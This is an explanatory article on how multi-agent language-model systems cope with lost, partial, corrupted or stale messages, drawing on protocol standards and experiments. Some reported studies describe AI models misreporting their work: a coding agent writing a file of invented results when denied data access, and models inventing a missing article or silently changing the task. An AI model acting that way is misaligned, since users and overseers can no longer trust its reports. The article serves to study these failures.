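# How multi-agent AI systems handle partial or garbled messages from other agents

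## What can go wrong with a message between agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop and gives it instructions for a role, a memory and tools, such as a search function or database access, so that its text can lead to actions. A multi-agent system splits one task among several agents, which coordinate by sending each other messages. Developers build these systems for tasks such as programming, office administration and work on websites.

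Older distributed software mostly exchanges messages in rigid formats, where each field has a fixed meaning and a damaged message tends to set off an error. LLM agents coordinate largely in ordinary language. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAS-FIRE* that, as a result, a failing system rarely crashes and instead carries on with text that reads well but is wrong.

A *message fault* is any accidental difference between what one agent sent and what the other received, including loss and delay. (An attacker can cause the same damage on purpose, as He, Lin and colleagues (2025) did in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* by intercepting and altering messages between agents, but the subject here is accidents.)

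### One message and its damaged versions

Suppose a shop uses four agents to handle refunds. Its rule is to give a full refund for goods returned unopened within 14 days of delivery. A planner breaks each case into steps and sends out requests. A worker looks up the order in the shop's records and reports what it finds, a verifier checks the report against the rule, and a decider grants or refuses the refund. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this chain of roles as one of three test arrangements in *When Messages Go Wrong*, the largest study of message faults so far. They use the term *evidence handoff* for the step where the worker passes its results to the agent that checks them or decides on them.

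For order 4127, the worker reports that the customer paid €84.50, that the parcel arrived on 9 March, and that it came back on 21 March with the seal broken. The return was soon enough at twelve days, but the customer had opened the goods and so should not get a full refund.

The report goes through several steps before the verifier can use it. The worker's model generates it piece by piece until the model finishes or reaches a length limit. Software then extracts the part meant for the verifier and puts it in a record. In Zhou and colleagues' formal description, the record also holds an identifier, the sender and addressee, the task, session and round, a version and a time. If the two agents run on different machines, the network splits the record into packets and the receiving end reassembles them. Software on the receiving side then queues the message, matches it to a task, parses it,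 and pastes its contents into the verifier's *context*, the text the model gets as input on its next call. It may shorten or summarise the contents first to make them fit. The verifier's model works only from that context, which doesn't show what the worker originally wrote unless software adds it.

| Fault | What reaches the verifier | Visible sign of damage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | Order 4127: paid €84.50, delivered 9 March, returned 21 March, seal broken. Log read 22 March. | – |
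| Loss | Nothing | Silence |
| Lateness | The original, after the verifier has stopped waiting | None in the text |
| Partial content, marked gap | Order 4127: paid €84.50, delivered 9 March, returned 21 March, se | The text breaks off |
| Partial content, unmarked gap | Order 4127: paid €84.50, delivered 9 March, returned 21 March. Log read 22 March. | None |
| Corruption | Order 4127: paid €48.50, delivered 9 March, returned 21 March, seal broken. Log read 22 March. | None |
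| Stale delivery | Order 4127: paid €84.50, delivered 9 March, not returned. Log read 15 March. | The date of the reading |
| Duplicate delivery | The original, twice | The repetition |
| Wrong addressee | Order 5310: paid €19.00, delivered 2 March, returned 5 March, unopened. Log read 22 March. | The order number |
| Broken format | {"order": 4127, "paid": 84.50, "seal": "broken" | The closing bracket is missing |

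A *partial message* is readable but missing some of its content, and a *corrupted message* is readable but has some of its content changed. The two partial versions in the table lack the same fact. The first has a *marked gap*, because the broken-off word shows that something is missing. The second has an *unmarked gap*, because it reads as a complete sentence, and it leads to a refund that the shop does not owe.

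Some of the other faults look milder than they are. A duplicate of the report does no harm, but a duplicate of the decider's order to pay €84.50 may send the money twice. The stale version was entirely true a week earlier. A report that goes to the wrong agent leaves one agent without it and gives another a report it should not use.

The list follows the seven families of faults in the classification by Zhou and colleagues, which they drew from 31 standards, protocol specifications and earlier studies. The classification describes faults as the receiving agent encounters them and keeps this strictly separate from their causes. The researchers' measurements, discussed later, support the reason for this separation.

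### Damaged, false and vague messages

Some bad messages are not message faults, because they arrive exactly as the sender wrote them. Suppose the verifier finds the line "Amount: €84.50" in its context. The worker may have correctly written "Amount already refunded: €84.50", and the software dropped two words on the way, which is a message fault. In the other two cases, the message arrived intact. The shop's page may have shown €48.50, and the worker reported the wrong amount, so the message is false. Or the amount may be right, but the message is vague because the worker didn't say whether it was the price, the payment or the refund.

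The verifier sees the same text whether the report was damaged in transit, false, or vague, but the remedies differ. Resending the report fixes only the damage. A false report requires checking the shop's records again, and a vague one requires asking the sender what it meant.

False messages often start inside an agent. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes these errors as arising spontaneously in the agent's own processing, after which they can spread through many later steps. It attributes vagueness to incomplete goals and ambiguous wording. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that the lead agent at first gave its helpers instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". No network or parser had altered these instructions, but the helpers duplicated each other's work.

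A receiving agent can tell little from the text alone about how an error got into a message, and researchers make use of this in their tests. To study what happens when an agent hallucinates, Jia and colleagues intercepted an agent's finished output and had a second model replace a correct fact with a plausible false one, or delete a hedge such as "likely", before passing the text on. This corrupts the message in transit, but it can stand in for a hallucination because the next agent gets the same input either way. Results on "hallucination" from such a test therefore also apply to corrupted messages, and vice versa.

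A missing message is also ambiguous, because a verifier that receives nothing cannot tell whether the report got lost or the worker never sent one. *Communication Boundary Failures in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) deals with errors made before a message is written, when an agent wrongly decides to act alone or wait instead of informing a particular agent.

### Where the damage comes from

Timeouts cause much of the loss and lateness. The receiving software waits for a set period and then continues without the message, so an answer that arrives a second too late is effectively lost or, worse, may turn up in the middle of a later step. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider agents on vehicles, drones and robots with intermittent links. They point out that reliable delivery does not solve the problem. An update can arrive complete,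 and would count as a success in the packet statistics, after the receiver has already reasoned from outdated information.

Length limits produce partial messages at both ends. On the sending side, software usually caps how much a model can write at once, and a report that reaches the cap stops there. The reader can tell that something is missing if the report stops mid-word, but not if it stops after a full sentence with two findings still to come. On the receiving side, a model can take in only so much text at once. When a long job exceeds that limit, the software drops the oldest messages or has a model summarise them. Jia and colleagues imitate this by deleting the early turns of a conversation, or everything that one particular agent contributed. In the refund case, an early message might well state the 14-day rule. A summary may also leave out "seal broken" as a minor detail if the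 model writing it doesn't have the rule in view.

Ordinary software bugs can also cause these problems. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22,848 closed problem reports from 21 software projects and kept the 944 that concerned several agents working together. These reports include many of the problems in the table above. One developer found that the software silently dropped attached files whenever a team of agents streamed its output. In another project, the final shared record omitted the contributions of some agents that ran in parallel. Other reports describe a second agent in a chain that often couldn't see what the first had stored, and an entry-point agent that occasionally sent malformed information to the others. In one case, the agents lost the website they were supposed to work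 on and kept using "example.com", which suggests that a default value replaced the missing one.

Rehman and colleagues file only 2.6% of the 944 reports under communication, with 12 about message formats and 6 about connections. However, they file much of what this section counts as a message fault under other headings. Memory and state alone includes 42 reports of lost context and 36 of agents seeing inconsistent versions of shared information. The counts also measure complaints rather than faults. When a message loses one line but still reads well, a developer has no reason to report it, so faults like this are probably the most under-reported.

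A message can be garbled while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a faulty configuration on some of its servers in August and September 2025 that occasionally gave a high probability to words that hardly fitted the context. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. A separate routing bug sent requests to servers set up for a different input length, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic was slow to find the causes, partly because the model often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so its tests did not capture what users were reporting. The postmortem covers requests in general rather than traffic between agents, but the same servers generate agents' messages.

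### What the network repairs

Zhou and colleagues tested how much trouble in the network reaches an agent. They used *fault injection*, which means deliberately disrupting a system to compare runs with and without the disruption. In this part of their study, they disturbed the underlying connection without directly altering the messages, then recorded the results at the application. Of the 3,780 runs, 180 were undisturbed controls.

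In 36.0% of the 3,600 disturbed runs, the researchers saw no symptom in any of the categories they tracked. That figure depends on which disturbances they chose and in what proportions, so it is not a rate for real networks. In the other runs, symptoms did not match causes one to one. A fixed delay led to a late message in 58.3% of its runs and a timeout in the other 41.7%. A timeout could also result from lost packets, irregular delays, a temporary split in the network, oversized packets, a connection reset or a stalled flow of data. An agent whose request has timed out can therefore tell very little about the cause.

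In these runs, corrupted packets never led an agent to accept corrupted text, and mostly they caused no tracked symptom. Zhou and colleagues do not test why, but they mention that network software uses checksums and retransmission, which very likely explains the result.

A checksum is a short code that the sender computes from the data and sends along with it. The receiver repeats the computation and compares. The crudest version just adds up the numbers by which computers store the characters. For "84.50" these are 56, 52, 46, 53 and 48, which makes 255. If interference turns the 8 into a 9, the sum at the far end is 256, the codes disagree, and the receiving machine throws the packet away. The sender gets no confirmation and sends it again. All that the agent could notice is a short delay. (Plain addition would miss "48.50", which has the same characters in another order and so the same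 sum. Better codes take position into account.)

Duplicates follow a similar pattern. No duplicate message appeared when the network duplicated a packet, but one appeared every time software retried a request. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) explained the difference in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. An application's retry looks like a new message to the network, so only the application can recognise and suppress the duplicate.

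### What the network cannot repair

A checksum can only detect errors introduced between the point where one machine computes it and the point where another checks it. Saltzer and colleagues describe a case at M.I.T. where programmers forgot this. Data passed through several gateway computers, with a checksum on every hop. One gateway developed a fault and swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data inside its own memory. The next checksum was computed from the swapped bytes, so the check passed. Over time the fault damaged the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts.

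The paper's conclusion, the *end-to-end principle*, is that some functions can be carried out completely and correctly only with the help of the application at the two ends. Its main example is copying a file from one computer to another without errors. The disk may misread the file, a program may miscopy it, or a machine may crash halfway, and even perfect transmission would not remove these threats. So the receiving program should read the finished copy back from its own disk, compute a checksum for the whole file, and send the checksum back to be compared with the original's. With this check, correctness no longer depends on the network being especially reliable.

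Repairs in the lower layers of the network still save time. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of arriving whole at the first attempt, and a file of 1,000 packets almost never does. Saltzer and colleagues accept such repairs for speed, but not as a substitute for the final check.

The principle matters more for agents than it did for files. A file transfer has succeeded when both ends hold the same bits. The verifier in the refund case may hold exactly the bits that the worker sent and still lack what it needs, because the worker misread the amount or a summariser left out the seal before any checksum was computed. Hu and colleagues make the related point that security checks can establish who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not how far it should influence what the receiver does next. Zhou and colleagues likewise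 conclude that the application has to validate the content itself. In the refund case, only an agent or program that has the refund rule can check that the report includes the amount paid, both dates and the condition of the goods, and that it is based on a recent enough reading of the log.

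## What structured protocols detect and what they miss

If messages have a fixed structure, a program can make some of these checks without understanding the case. If the worker reports on order 4127 by filling in named fields, software can detect a missing field or text where a number belongs. Such errors are much harder to detect in a sentence. Designers of agent languages worked out most of this structure in the 1990s, and today's protocols reuse much of it.

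### Purpose, content and conversation

KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) dates from the early 1990s. A KQML message names an act, such as asking or telling, and carries content that may be in any formal language. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, later published an agent communication language, FIPA ACL, with the same basic structure. Labrou, Finin and Peng surveyed the field when these were the only two fully specified agent communication languages. They complained that debates about formal meaning had crowded out the practical questions that robust systems depend on.

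FIPA (2002) defines 13 standard parameters for a message. Only the *performative* is compulsory, and it gives the message's purpose, such as to inform, request or refuse. The *content* holds the fact or action the message is about. Every message in an exchange carries the same *conversation identifier*, which is unique across all agents, and a pair of labels links each reply to the message it answers. The sender can also set a deadline for the reply.

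This separation limits the damage a fault can do. If the content arrives garbled but the other fields are intact, the verifier can still ask the right agent about the right case. It can also avoid filing a reply with an unfamiliar conversation identifier under the wrong customer. The performative matters just as much, because "refund €84.50 on order 4127" reports a payment if the message is an *inform* and causes one if it is a *request*.

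FIPA also let agents leave out parameters whose values the receiver could work out from the conversation. It specified no mechanism for doing this, so each receiver had to work them out in its own way. FIPA warned that systems which omit parameters might not be able to work with each other.

### FIPA's "not-understood" reply

FIPA (2002) defined 22 communicative acts but required compliant agents to implement only one, *not-understood*. An agent sends it when it notices that another agent has done something it doesn't understand, usually sending a message. The receiving agent may have no code for that kind of act, or it may have expected a different message at that point in a fixed sequence. Agents also send *not-understood* when they don't recognise a parameter or can't process its value.

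FIPA's `not-understood` reply contains the act that the agent didn't understand, typically the original message, and a reason. In FIPA's example, an agent receives a question that uses an unfamiliar vocabulary called "www". It sends back the question with the reason `(unknown (ontology "www"))`. The original sender may not understand the reason, though FIPA expects a cooperative agent to try to explain the problem constructively. Because the reply quotes the original message, the sender can also compare the quote with what it sent and find damage that occurred in transit.

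In FIPA's logic the reply is a special case of *inform*. Agent *i* may send it to agent *j* under the condition

B*ᵢ*α ∧ ¬B*ᵢ*(Bif*ⱼ*α ∨ Uif*ⱼ*α)

which means that *i* believes α and does not believe that *j* already has a view on α, whether firm (Bif) or uncertain (Uif). Here α combines the reason with the claim that some event happened and that *j* brought it about. The intended effect is that *j* comes to believe α. FIPA conceded that no such formula fully captures what it is not to understand something.

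The sender can largely choose what to do next. The reply means that the receiver has not acted on the message, so the sender can resend it, rephrase it or try another agent without the risk of ordering the same thing twice. However, the reply can come at any point in an exchange, and under FIPA's rules for longer interactions, it may end the whole exchange and cancel the commitments made in it. The sender then has to start again.

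All of this depends on the receiver detecting a problem. A traditional agent detects one when a message doesn't match the communicative acts and vocabularies in its code. The report that lacks "seal broken" still matches, so it triggers no reply. An agent built on a language model may detect even fewer problems, because the model can produce a plausible continuation for almost any text, including half a sentence.

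### Error replies in current protocols

Most current protocols write messages in JSON, a text format that puts named fields inside brackets. Many also use JSON-RPC, a small convention for requests and replies. A request names a method, supplies parameters and carries an identifier. The reply repeats the identifier and contains either a result or an error with a numeric code, such as −32700 for text that is not valid JSON or −32602 for unsuitable parameters. If the receiver can't read the identifier because of the damage, the error reply has an empty value instead, and the sender has to work out which request failed.

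The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, uses JSON-RPC to connect models to tools such as database queries. It has one-way messages, called notifications, which carry no identifier and which the receiver must not answer, so the sender gets no error reply if one arrives damaged. Under MCP, software that times out waiting for a reply may report this to its own agent in the format of a JSON-RPC error, but it should make sure that the report can't be mistaken for an answer from the other side.

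The Model Context Protocol's current tool specification, *Tools* (2026), divides failures into two groups according to whether a model can probably fix them. An unknown tool, a malformed request or a server fault produces a *protocol error*, an ordinary JSON-RPC error reply. A date in the wrong format, a failed call to an outside service or a breach of a business rule produces a *tool execution error*. This arrives as a normal result with the flag `isError: true` and an explanation, for example that a departure date must be in the future.

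The client, meaning the software around the model, should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct its call. The client may also pass on protocol errors, but the model is less likely to recover from those. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for programmers, is stricter: protocol errors never reach the model. Invalid arguments used to count as protocol errors, so a model that tried to book a flight for a past date might never have been told what was wrong. A Model Context Protocol proposal reclassified them as tool execution errors, and the current specification follows it.

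MCP requires servers to validate all inputs. A server may also publish a *schema* for its results, a formal description of the fields and data types they must have, and its results must then conform to that schema. MCP recommends, but does not require, that clients check this. It places no requirements on the model, which may repeat a failed call, change it, report the failure or carry on as though nothing had happened.

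A server can also request missing information by answering a call with a result of type `input_required`, which lists its questions and the form each answer should take. The client then repeats the call under a new identifier and includes the answers.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents, builds a similar option into each task. A task has a state, such as working, completed, failed, rejected or input-required. *Input-required* means that the agent doing the work has stopped until it gets more information, and the agent that gave it the task can continue by sending a further message with the same task identifier. The protocol supplies the state, but the working agent has to decide when to use it. A worker that doesn't notice a missing detail will go straight on to "completed". (When agents do ask is a subject for a later section.)

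### Four damaged reports

Suppose the shop now wants the worker's report in this form:

`{"order": 4127, "paid": 84.50, "delivered": "2026-03-09", "returned": "2026-03-21", "seal": "broken"}`

The schema specifies a whole number for the order, a number of at least zero for the payment, two dates, and either "intact" or "broken" for the seal. Every field is required except the seal, because the shop also sells goods without seals.

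The report can go through three checks. A *parser* turns the text into fields and fails if the text is not valid JSON. A schema check, or *validator*, compares the fields with the schema. A *semantic check* tests whether the values make sense when compared with each other, with the refund rule or with another record.

| Damage to the report | Parser | Schema check | Semantic check |
|---|---|---|---|
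| Closing bracket missing | Rejects it | Not reached | Not reached |
| "paid" missing (compulsory) | Accepts it | Rejects it | Not reached |
| "seal" missing (optional) | Accepts it | Accepts it | Rejects it if the check includes the refund rule and knows that this product comes sealed |
| "paid" is 48.50 | Accepts it | Accepts it | Rejects it only if the check has another record of the payment |

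A parser can easily detect a broken bracket, but models often make small mistakes in JSON, so some developers use software that repairs the output by adding missing brackets. This can hide the fact that a message was cut off. Suppose the report hit a length limit just after the return date, before the part about the seal. Once the software adds a bracket, the report is valid JSON and satisfies the schema, so the verifier can't tell that the seal is missing from it.

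The shop could catch the missing seal by making that field compulsory and allowing "not applicable" as a value. It should also allow "unknown", because otherwise a worker that can't find the condition of the goods has to write something, and the schema will accept a guess.

The wrong payment is harder to detect because €48.50 is a positive amount and a plausible price, so no general rule about payments would exclude it. Detecting the error requires checking the amount against a second source for that particular payment, such as the card company's record.

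A message can pass schema validation and still contain a wrong value. In one example in the MCP specification, a weather tool's result must include a temperature. The schema requires a number, and a note beside it gives the unit as Celsius. Another example on the same page has a reading of 72°F. If a server put that 72 into the temperature field, the result would pass, because validators check the data type and ignore the note.

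### How agents cope when a tool fails

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) used bug reports to find out how MCP tools fail in practice. A language model classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public software projects, which left 13,824 usable reports of failures. The tool returned an explicit error in 71.2% of these failures, answered late or never in 9.7%, and returned bad content without an error in 19.1%.

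By their counts, about 4% of failures involved a result of the wrong type or structure, which a schema check could catch, and about 15% involved a result that was well formed but wrong. The true share of well-formed but wrong results is probably larger, as with Rehman and colleagues' counts.

The researchers then built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and reproduces this mixture of faults. It can return an error message, alter characters or words, change a data type, delay an answer or withhold it. They gave 25 tasks to agents in three frameworks, each running on two sizes of gpt-oss, a family of open models from OpenAI. They repeated each task three times under each of three conditions (no injector, an idle injector and an active one), for a total of 1,350 runs, 450 of them with the injector active.

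Another language model scored task completion, and the average fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 with the faults on. Yet 88% to 97% of runs still finished, depending on framework and model, compared with 95% to 100% when the injector was idle. Even among runs that finished under both conditions, the score fell by 57%. A monitor that recorded only whether agents finished would have missed most of the damage.

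The fall doesn't show how badly agents handle content damaged without an error message, because most of the mixture was explicit errors. It also overstates how badly they handle errors. In 91.3% of the failures the fault was permanent, so retrying the call would have failed again. Even a perfect agent could often only report that the tool was down, and the judge would probably have penalized it for not finishing the task.

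The 120-billion-parameter model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter model. It also finished slightly fewer of the runs with faults (91.1% against 95.6%), though this difference may be due to chance. Iannillo and colleagues think the framework's error handling may matter more than model size, but they call their evidence suggestive, and two models from one family are too few to settle the question.

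In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) distinguished explicit tool errors from bad data. They recorded an agent's run with working tools, then replayed it with one tool response altered, so they could attribute any difference between the runs to that response. They wrote or adapted ten scenarios for each fault and tested them on five set-ups, two using Gemini 2.5 Flash and one each using DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini. An agent passed if it acknowledged the fault or otherwise avoided relying on the bad response.

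| Altered tool response | Passed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 43 |
| Server error | 47 |
| Permission denied | 44 |
| Field renamed or removed | 50 |
| Out-of-date value | 25 |
| Two tools contradict each other | 26 |
| Answer to a different question | 23 |
| Empty result without an error | 21 |

Agents passed 134 of 150 runs with an announced error (the first three rows) and 95 of 200 with bad data (the last four). They also noticed every renamed or removed field, presumably because the value they wanted was missing from its expected place.

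In one scenario, the task was to report India's current population. The altered response gave the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion instead of the 2024 estimate of 1.43 billion. Three of the five set-ups presented the old figure as current, even though the response included the year, which was enough to spot the problem. A schema would not have caught the error, because 2011 is a valid year.

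Each of the five set-ups did worse on bad data than on announced errors, and the gap was wide. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the pattern as a hypothesis.

Adding software that retried failed calls raised the passes of Llama, the weakest agent, from 3 to 10 out of ten runs on timeouts and from 5 to 10 on server errors. On out-of-date values, where nothing triggered a retry, its passes went from 4 to 3. The gains also depend on the test design, which damaged a single call and let the retry through. Retrying would have done little against the permanent faults that dominated Iannillo and colleagues' bug reports.

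Both experiments damaged replies from tools, which come with an error flag and sometimes a schema. A worker agent's prose report usually has neither, so even fewer faults are likely to be obvious in messages between agents.

### How the error reaches the model

Even when an error is reported, the agent that receives it still has to respond correctly. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied this in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The correct response was to repeat the same call after a temporary failure, to change an argument named in the error after a fixable failure, and to stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable failure, such as a denied permission.

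When the error stayed in the tool's reply, where it normally appears, five of the first six models repeated the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then deleted the failed call and moved the error into a note from the software, placed in the user's part of the conversation. With this change, the same five models responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors almost every time.

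When the researchers combined the change with a sentence of advice, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after only 2% of unrecoverable errors, down from 95% when they left the conversation alone. Stronger wording didn't help a smaller Llama model, which kept calling tools in all 60 cases despite the instruction "Do not call any tool again." When the researchers instead left the failed call in place and added the note after it as a new user message, Llama 3.3 70B stopped every time.

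They built that version into the software that runs the models and tested it on longer tasks. On ToolMaze, a set of tasks with failing tools, it raised the pass rate on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. On another test set, Loud/Quiet, it made no measurable difference, possibly because improving one step seldom changes the outcome of a long task.

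The note had a clear effect in a small test with a coding agent that lacked permission to fetch some data. With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 7 runs and wrote a file of invented results in 5.

The software had to infer the kind of error from its wording and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. Client software that was given the exact kind of each fault did 17 to 19 points better. Today's protocols seldom specify the kind of fault. Woo and colleagues cite an audit of MCP servers in which typed fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never gave a cause or a remedy.

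Advice to retry can also cause a double payment if the first order went through before the request timed out. Woo and colleagues' software can't identify which calls are safe to repeat, so they would restrict the advice to calls that only read data, have the same effect however often they run, or go through a system that filters out duplicates.

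## How language models fill gaps from expectation

If no parser or validator rejects a damaged message, its text goes into the receiving agent's context and the model has to interpret it, which it often does correctly. A model that reads "retuned unopend" in a refund report will almost certainly take it to mean "returned unopened". But if the report has lost its line about the seal, the model may assume that the parcel was unopened because most returned parcels are. *Gap-filling* means supplying missing content from expectation instead of evidence.

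### Reading as inference under noise

People also repair what they read and hear. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, explained this as statistical inference. Theories of reading had typically assumed that the words arrive without errors. If errors are possible, the reader has to work out which original message most probably lies behind the words that arrived. *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, a later study in the same tradition, gives the formula:

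P(intended | received) ∝ P(received | intended) × P(intended)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability that someone would send this message. The term before it is the probability that the channel would turn this message into what arrived. The reader multiplies the two for every candidate message and scales the results so they add up to one (∝ means "is proportional to").

Gibson and colleagues tested how people interpret implausible sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter." Many people take it to mean that the daughter got the candle, which makes sense if the word "to" is missing. "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" is just as absurd, but the reader would have to suppose that someone had added a "to". People reinterpret this kind of sentence less often, probably because they expect words to be left out more often than added.

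The same reasoning applies to messages between agents. Suppose an agent that manages stock receives orders for one product, and 89% of them are for 150 units, 10% for 110 and 1% for 10.

First, suppose a message arrives with a marked gap, as "1?0". Only 150 and 110 fit. If the channel is equally likely to lose either middle digit, the result depends only on the prior, and the probability of 150 is 0.89 / (0.89 + 0.10), or 0.90.

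Now suppose "10" arrives. It may be a real order for 10, or it may be a three-digit order with an unmarked gap. Say the channel drops the middle digit of three-digit numbers 0.1% of the time and leaves two-digit numbers alone. A real order for 10 has a probability of 0.01, and a damaged larger order has a probability of 0.99 × 0.001, or 0.00099. The probability that the customer wants 10 is then 0.01 / 0.01099, or 0.91. If the channel drops the digit 5% of the time, the probability of a damaged larger order rises to 0.0495, and the probability that the customer wants 10 falls to 0.17.

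| What arrives | Middle digit dropped | 150 intended | 110 intended | 10 intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1?0" | (gap is visible) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| "10" | 0.1% of the time | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| "10" | 5% of the time | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The two rows for "10" have the same message and expectations but lead to opposite conclusions. The conclusion changes at a drop rate of about 1%. To guess well, an agent therefore needs an estimate of the drop rate. It seldom has one, because its context contains the text of the message but no record of how often the software loses part of a message.

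The example also shows where guesses fail. A receiver that always reads "1?0" as 150 is right nine times out of ten, but it gets every order for 110 wrong. At a 5% drop rate, a receiver that always reads "10" as 150 is usually right too, and it misreads every customer who really wanted 10. The mistakes all fall on the unusual orders. In the refund case these are the opened parcels, which are exactly what the shop's check is meant to find. (Whether a 90% chance is good enough to act on depends on what a mistake costs compared with asking the sender, which a later section takes up.)

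### Do language models make this calculation?

Nobody has shown that language models fill gaps from expectation. Training a model to predict text gives it something like a prior, because it learns which sentences are likely. It probably also learns what common typing errors look like. But it can't learn from general text how often a particular shop's software drops a field.

Researchers who want the full calculation add a model of the channel themselves. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) studies certain nonsensical comparisons that people tend to accept. The researchers took the probabilities of possible intended sentences from language models and assumed that the probability of a corruption falls exponentially with the number of edits it requires.

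The alternative is to compare behaviour. The experiments from here on test single models on text from researchers, not agents receiving messages from other agents. They are relevant because a received message also reaches the model as text in its context. But they can't give error rates for a working multi-agent system, where another agent might catch a wrong guess or build on it.

In some tests, models resemble people. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) repeated the candle experiment with ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model. ChatGPT reinterpreted 92% of the implausible sentences that a missing "to" could explain, and a smaller share of those that an extra "to" could explain. Vicuna did not show this pattern. A model could produce the pattern without calculating anything, for instance by imitating how people respond to such sentences. According to *Constraints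 on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, researchers disagree about whether people themselves misread these sentences or read them correctly and then make a mistake when answering the question.

Expectation can also cause a model to misread a message that arrived intact. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), models answered questions about implausible sentences, either alone or together with a second task. With the second task, they more often failed to confirm the literal meaning of an implausible sentence. GPT-4o had frequent trouble with passive sentences (the classic example from research on people is "The dog was bitten by the man"). Agents usually read messages while doing other work, so they may be prone to the same mistake, though the experiment did not test this.

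### Repairing damaged wording

Language models can use expectation to repair a message well when the damage affects its form and enough of its content survives. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) tested whether models could restore sentences with scrambled letters. Even with the heaviest scrambling, GPT-4 removed 95% of the difference between the scrambled sentence and the original, measured in single-character edits. It also answered questions about a scrambled passage almost as well as about a clean one. Most other models of the time struggled with text this damaged.

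In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tested how well five open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters answered questions on science, common sense and short passages when the text was damaged. They deleted words, replaced them with words such as "the" and "of", shuffled the letters inside words, or inserted irrelevant sentences. Deletion and replacement did the most harm, shuffled letters did less, and irrelevant sentences did the least. Performance fell most when the models had to find a fact in a passage.

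In all these tests, Garg and Beck left the answer options intact and never deleted the words in a passage that contained the answer. A correct answer therefore shows that a model could find a fact that was still there in damaged text, but not that it could recover a lost one.

A lost item is recoverable if the rest of the message determines it. Garg and Beck also trained small models on error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. One of these models could still give the correct next number about half the time when 40% of the earlier numbers were wrong or missing. After further training on damaged sequences, it could do so when 90% of the earlier numbers were damaged. A sequence like this repeats the same rule at every step, so a few intact numbers are enough. But a model can't work out the condition of the seal in the refund report from the dates or the order number.

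Garg and Beck then looked at how the repair happens inside the models. A model processes text in layers, each of which updates an internal state for every position. They ran the models on a damaged input and replaced the state at some positions with the state from the undamaged version. In early layers, this changed the result most at the damaged positions. In later layers, it mattered more at the intact positions, and finally at the last position, where the model produces its answer. The repair seems to build up gradually across the text, and switching off some or all of the attention heads (components of each layer) in any one layer of the small model made little difference. These results describe where the repair happens, but don't establish that the model weighs its prior expectations against how often faults occur.

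The internal state also held information about failures before the model had written anything. A simple classifier that used only the state after the first layer could predict which damaged inputs would lead to wrong answers, with an average score of 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 10% of inputs it rated riskiest contained 2.6 times as many failures as a random 10%. A developer could use such a classifier to decide which messages to check again, but this requires access to the model's internals, and the classifier works best on the kinds of input it was trained on.

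A separate repair step can make matters worse. In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024), one model corrected a garbled instruction before passing it to another. When Llama 2 7B made the corrections, it sometimes added invented content, and the second model did worse than it had with the garbled version. Llama 2 7B is old and small, but a stronger model could still cause a similar problem, though less often. Correction also removes the visible signs that an instruction was garbled. Software that adds a missing bracket to cut-off JSON similarly hides that the message was cut off.

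### Inventing missing facts

A different problem arises when the missing content is a fact or a whole document that can't be inferred from the rest of the text. In *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) studied what they call *intent hallucination*, where a model leaves out part of a request or responds to something that isn't in it. In one group of tests, they gave a model a task that required three inputs but left one out. For example, they asked it to judge how well a response answered a question according to an article, without providing the question. A good answer would point out the missing input and ask for it or decline to continue.

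Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, gave fully satisfactory answers in only 7% to 29% of cases when asked to evaluate a response, 7% to 22% when asked to explain how three articles were related, and 4% to 11% when asked to summarise and compare them. An answer counted as fully satisfactory only if it met every requirement that the scoring model, GPT-4o, had found in the request, so these figures do not measure how often the models invented information. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, and none were reasoning models.

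The answers are more informative than the scores. When the question was missing, some models changed the task without saying so and judged how well the response summarised the article instead of whether it answered the question. Others made up the missing article and then analysed it. Sometimes they first stated that the article was hypothetical, so they had clearly detected the gap and filled it anyway. If a verifier made up a worker's missing report in the same way, the decider might get a complete and well-argued assessment of evidence that nobody had collected.

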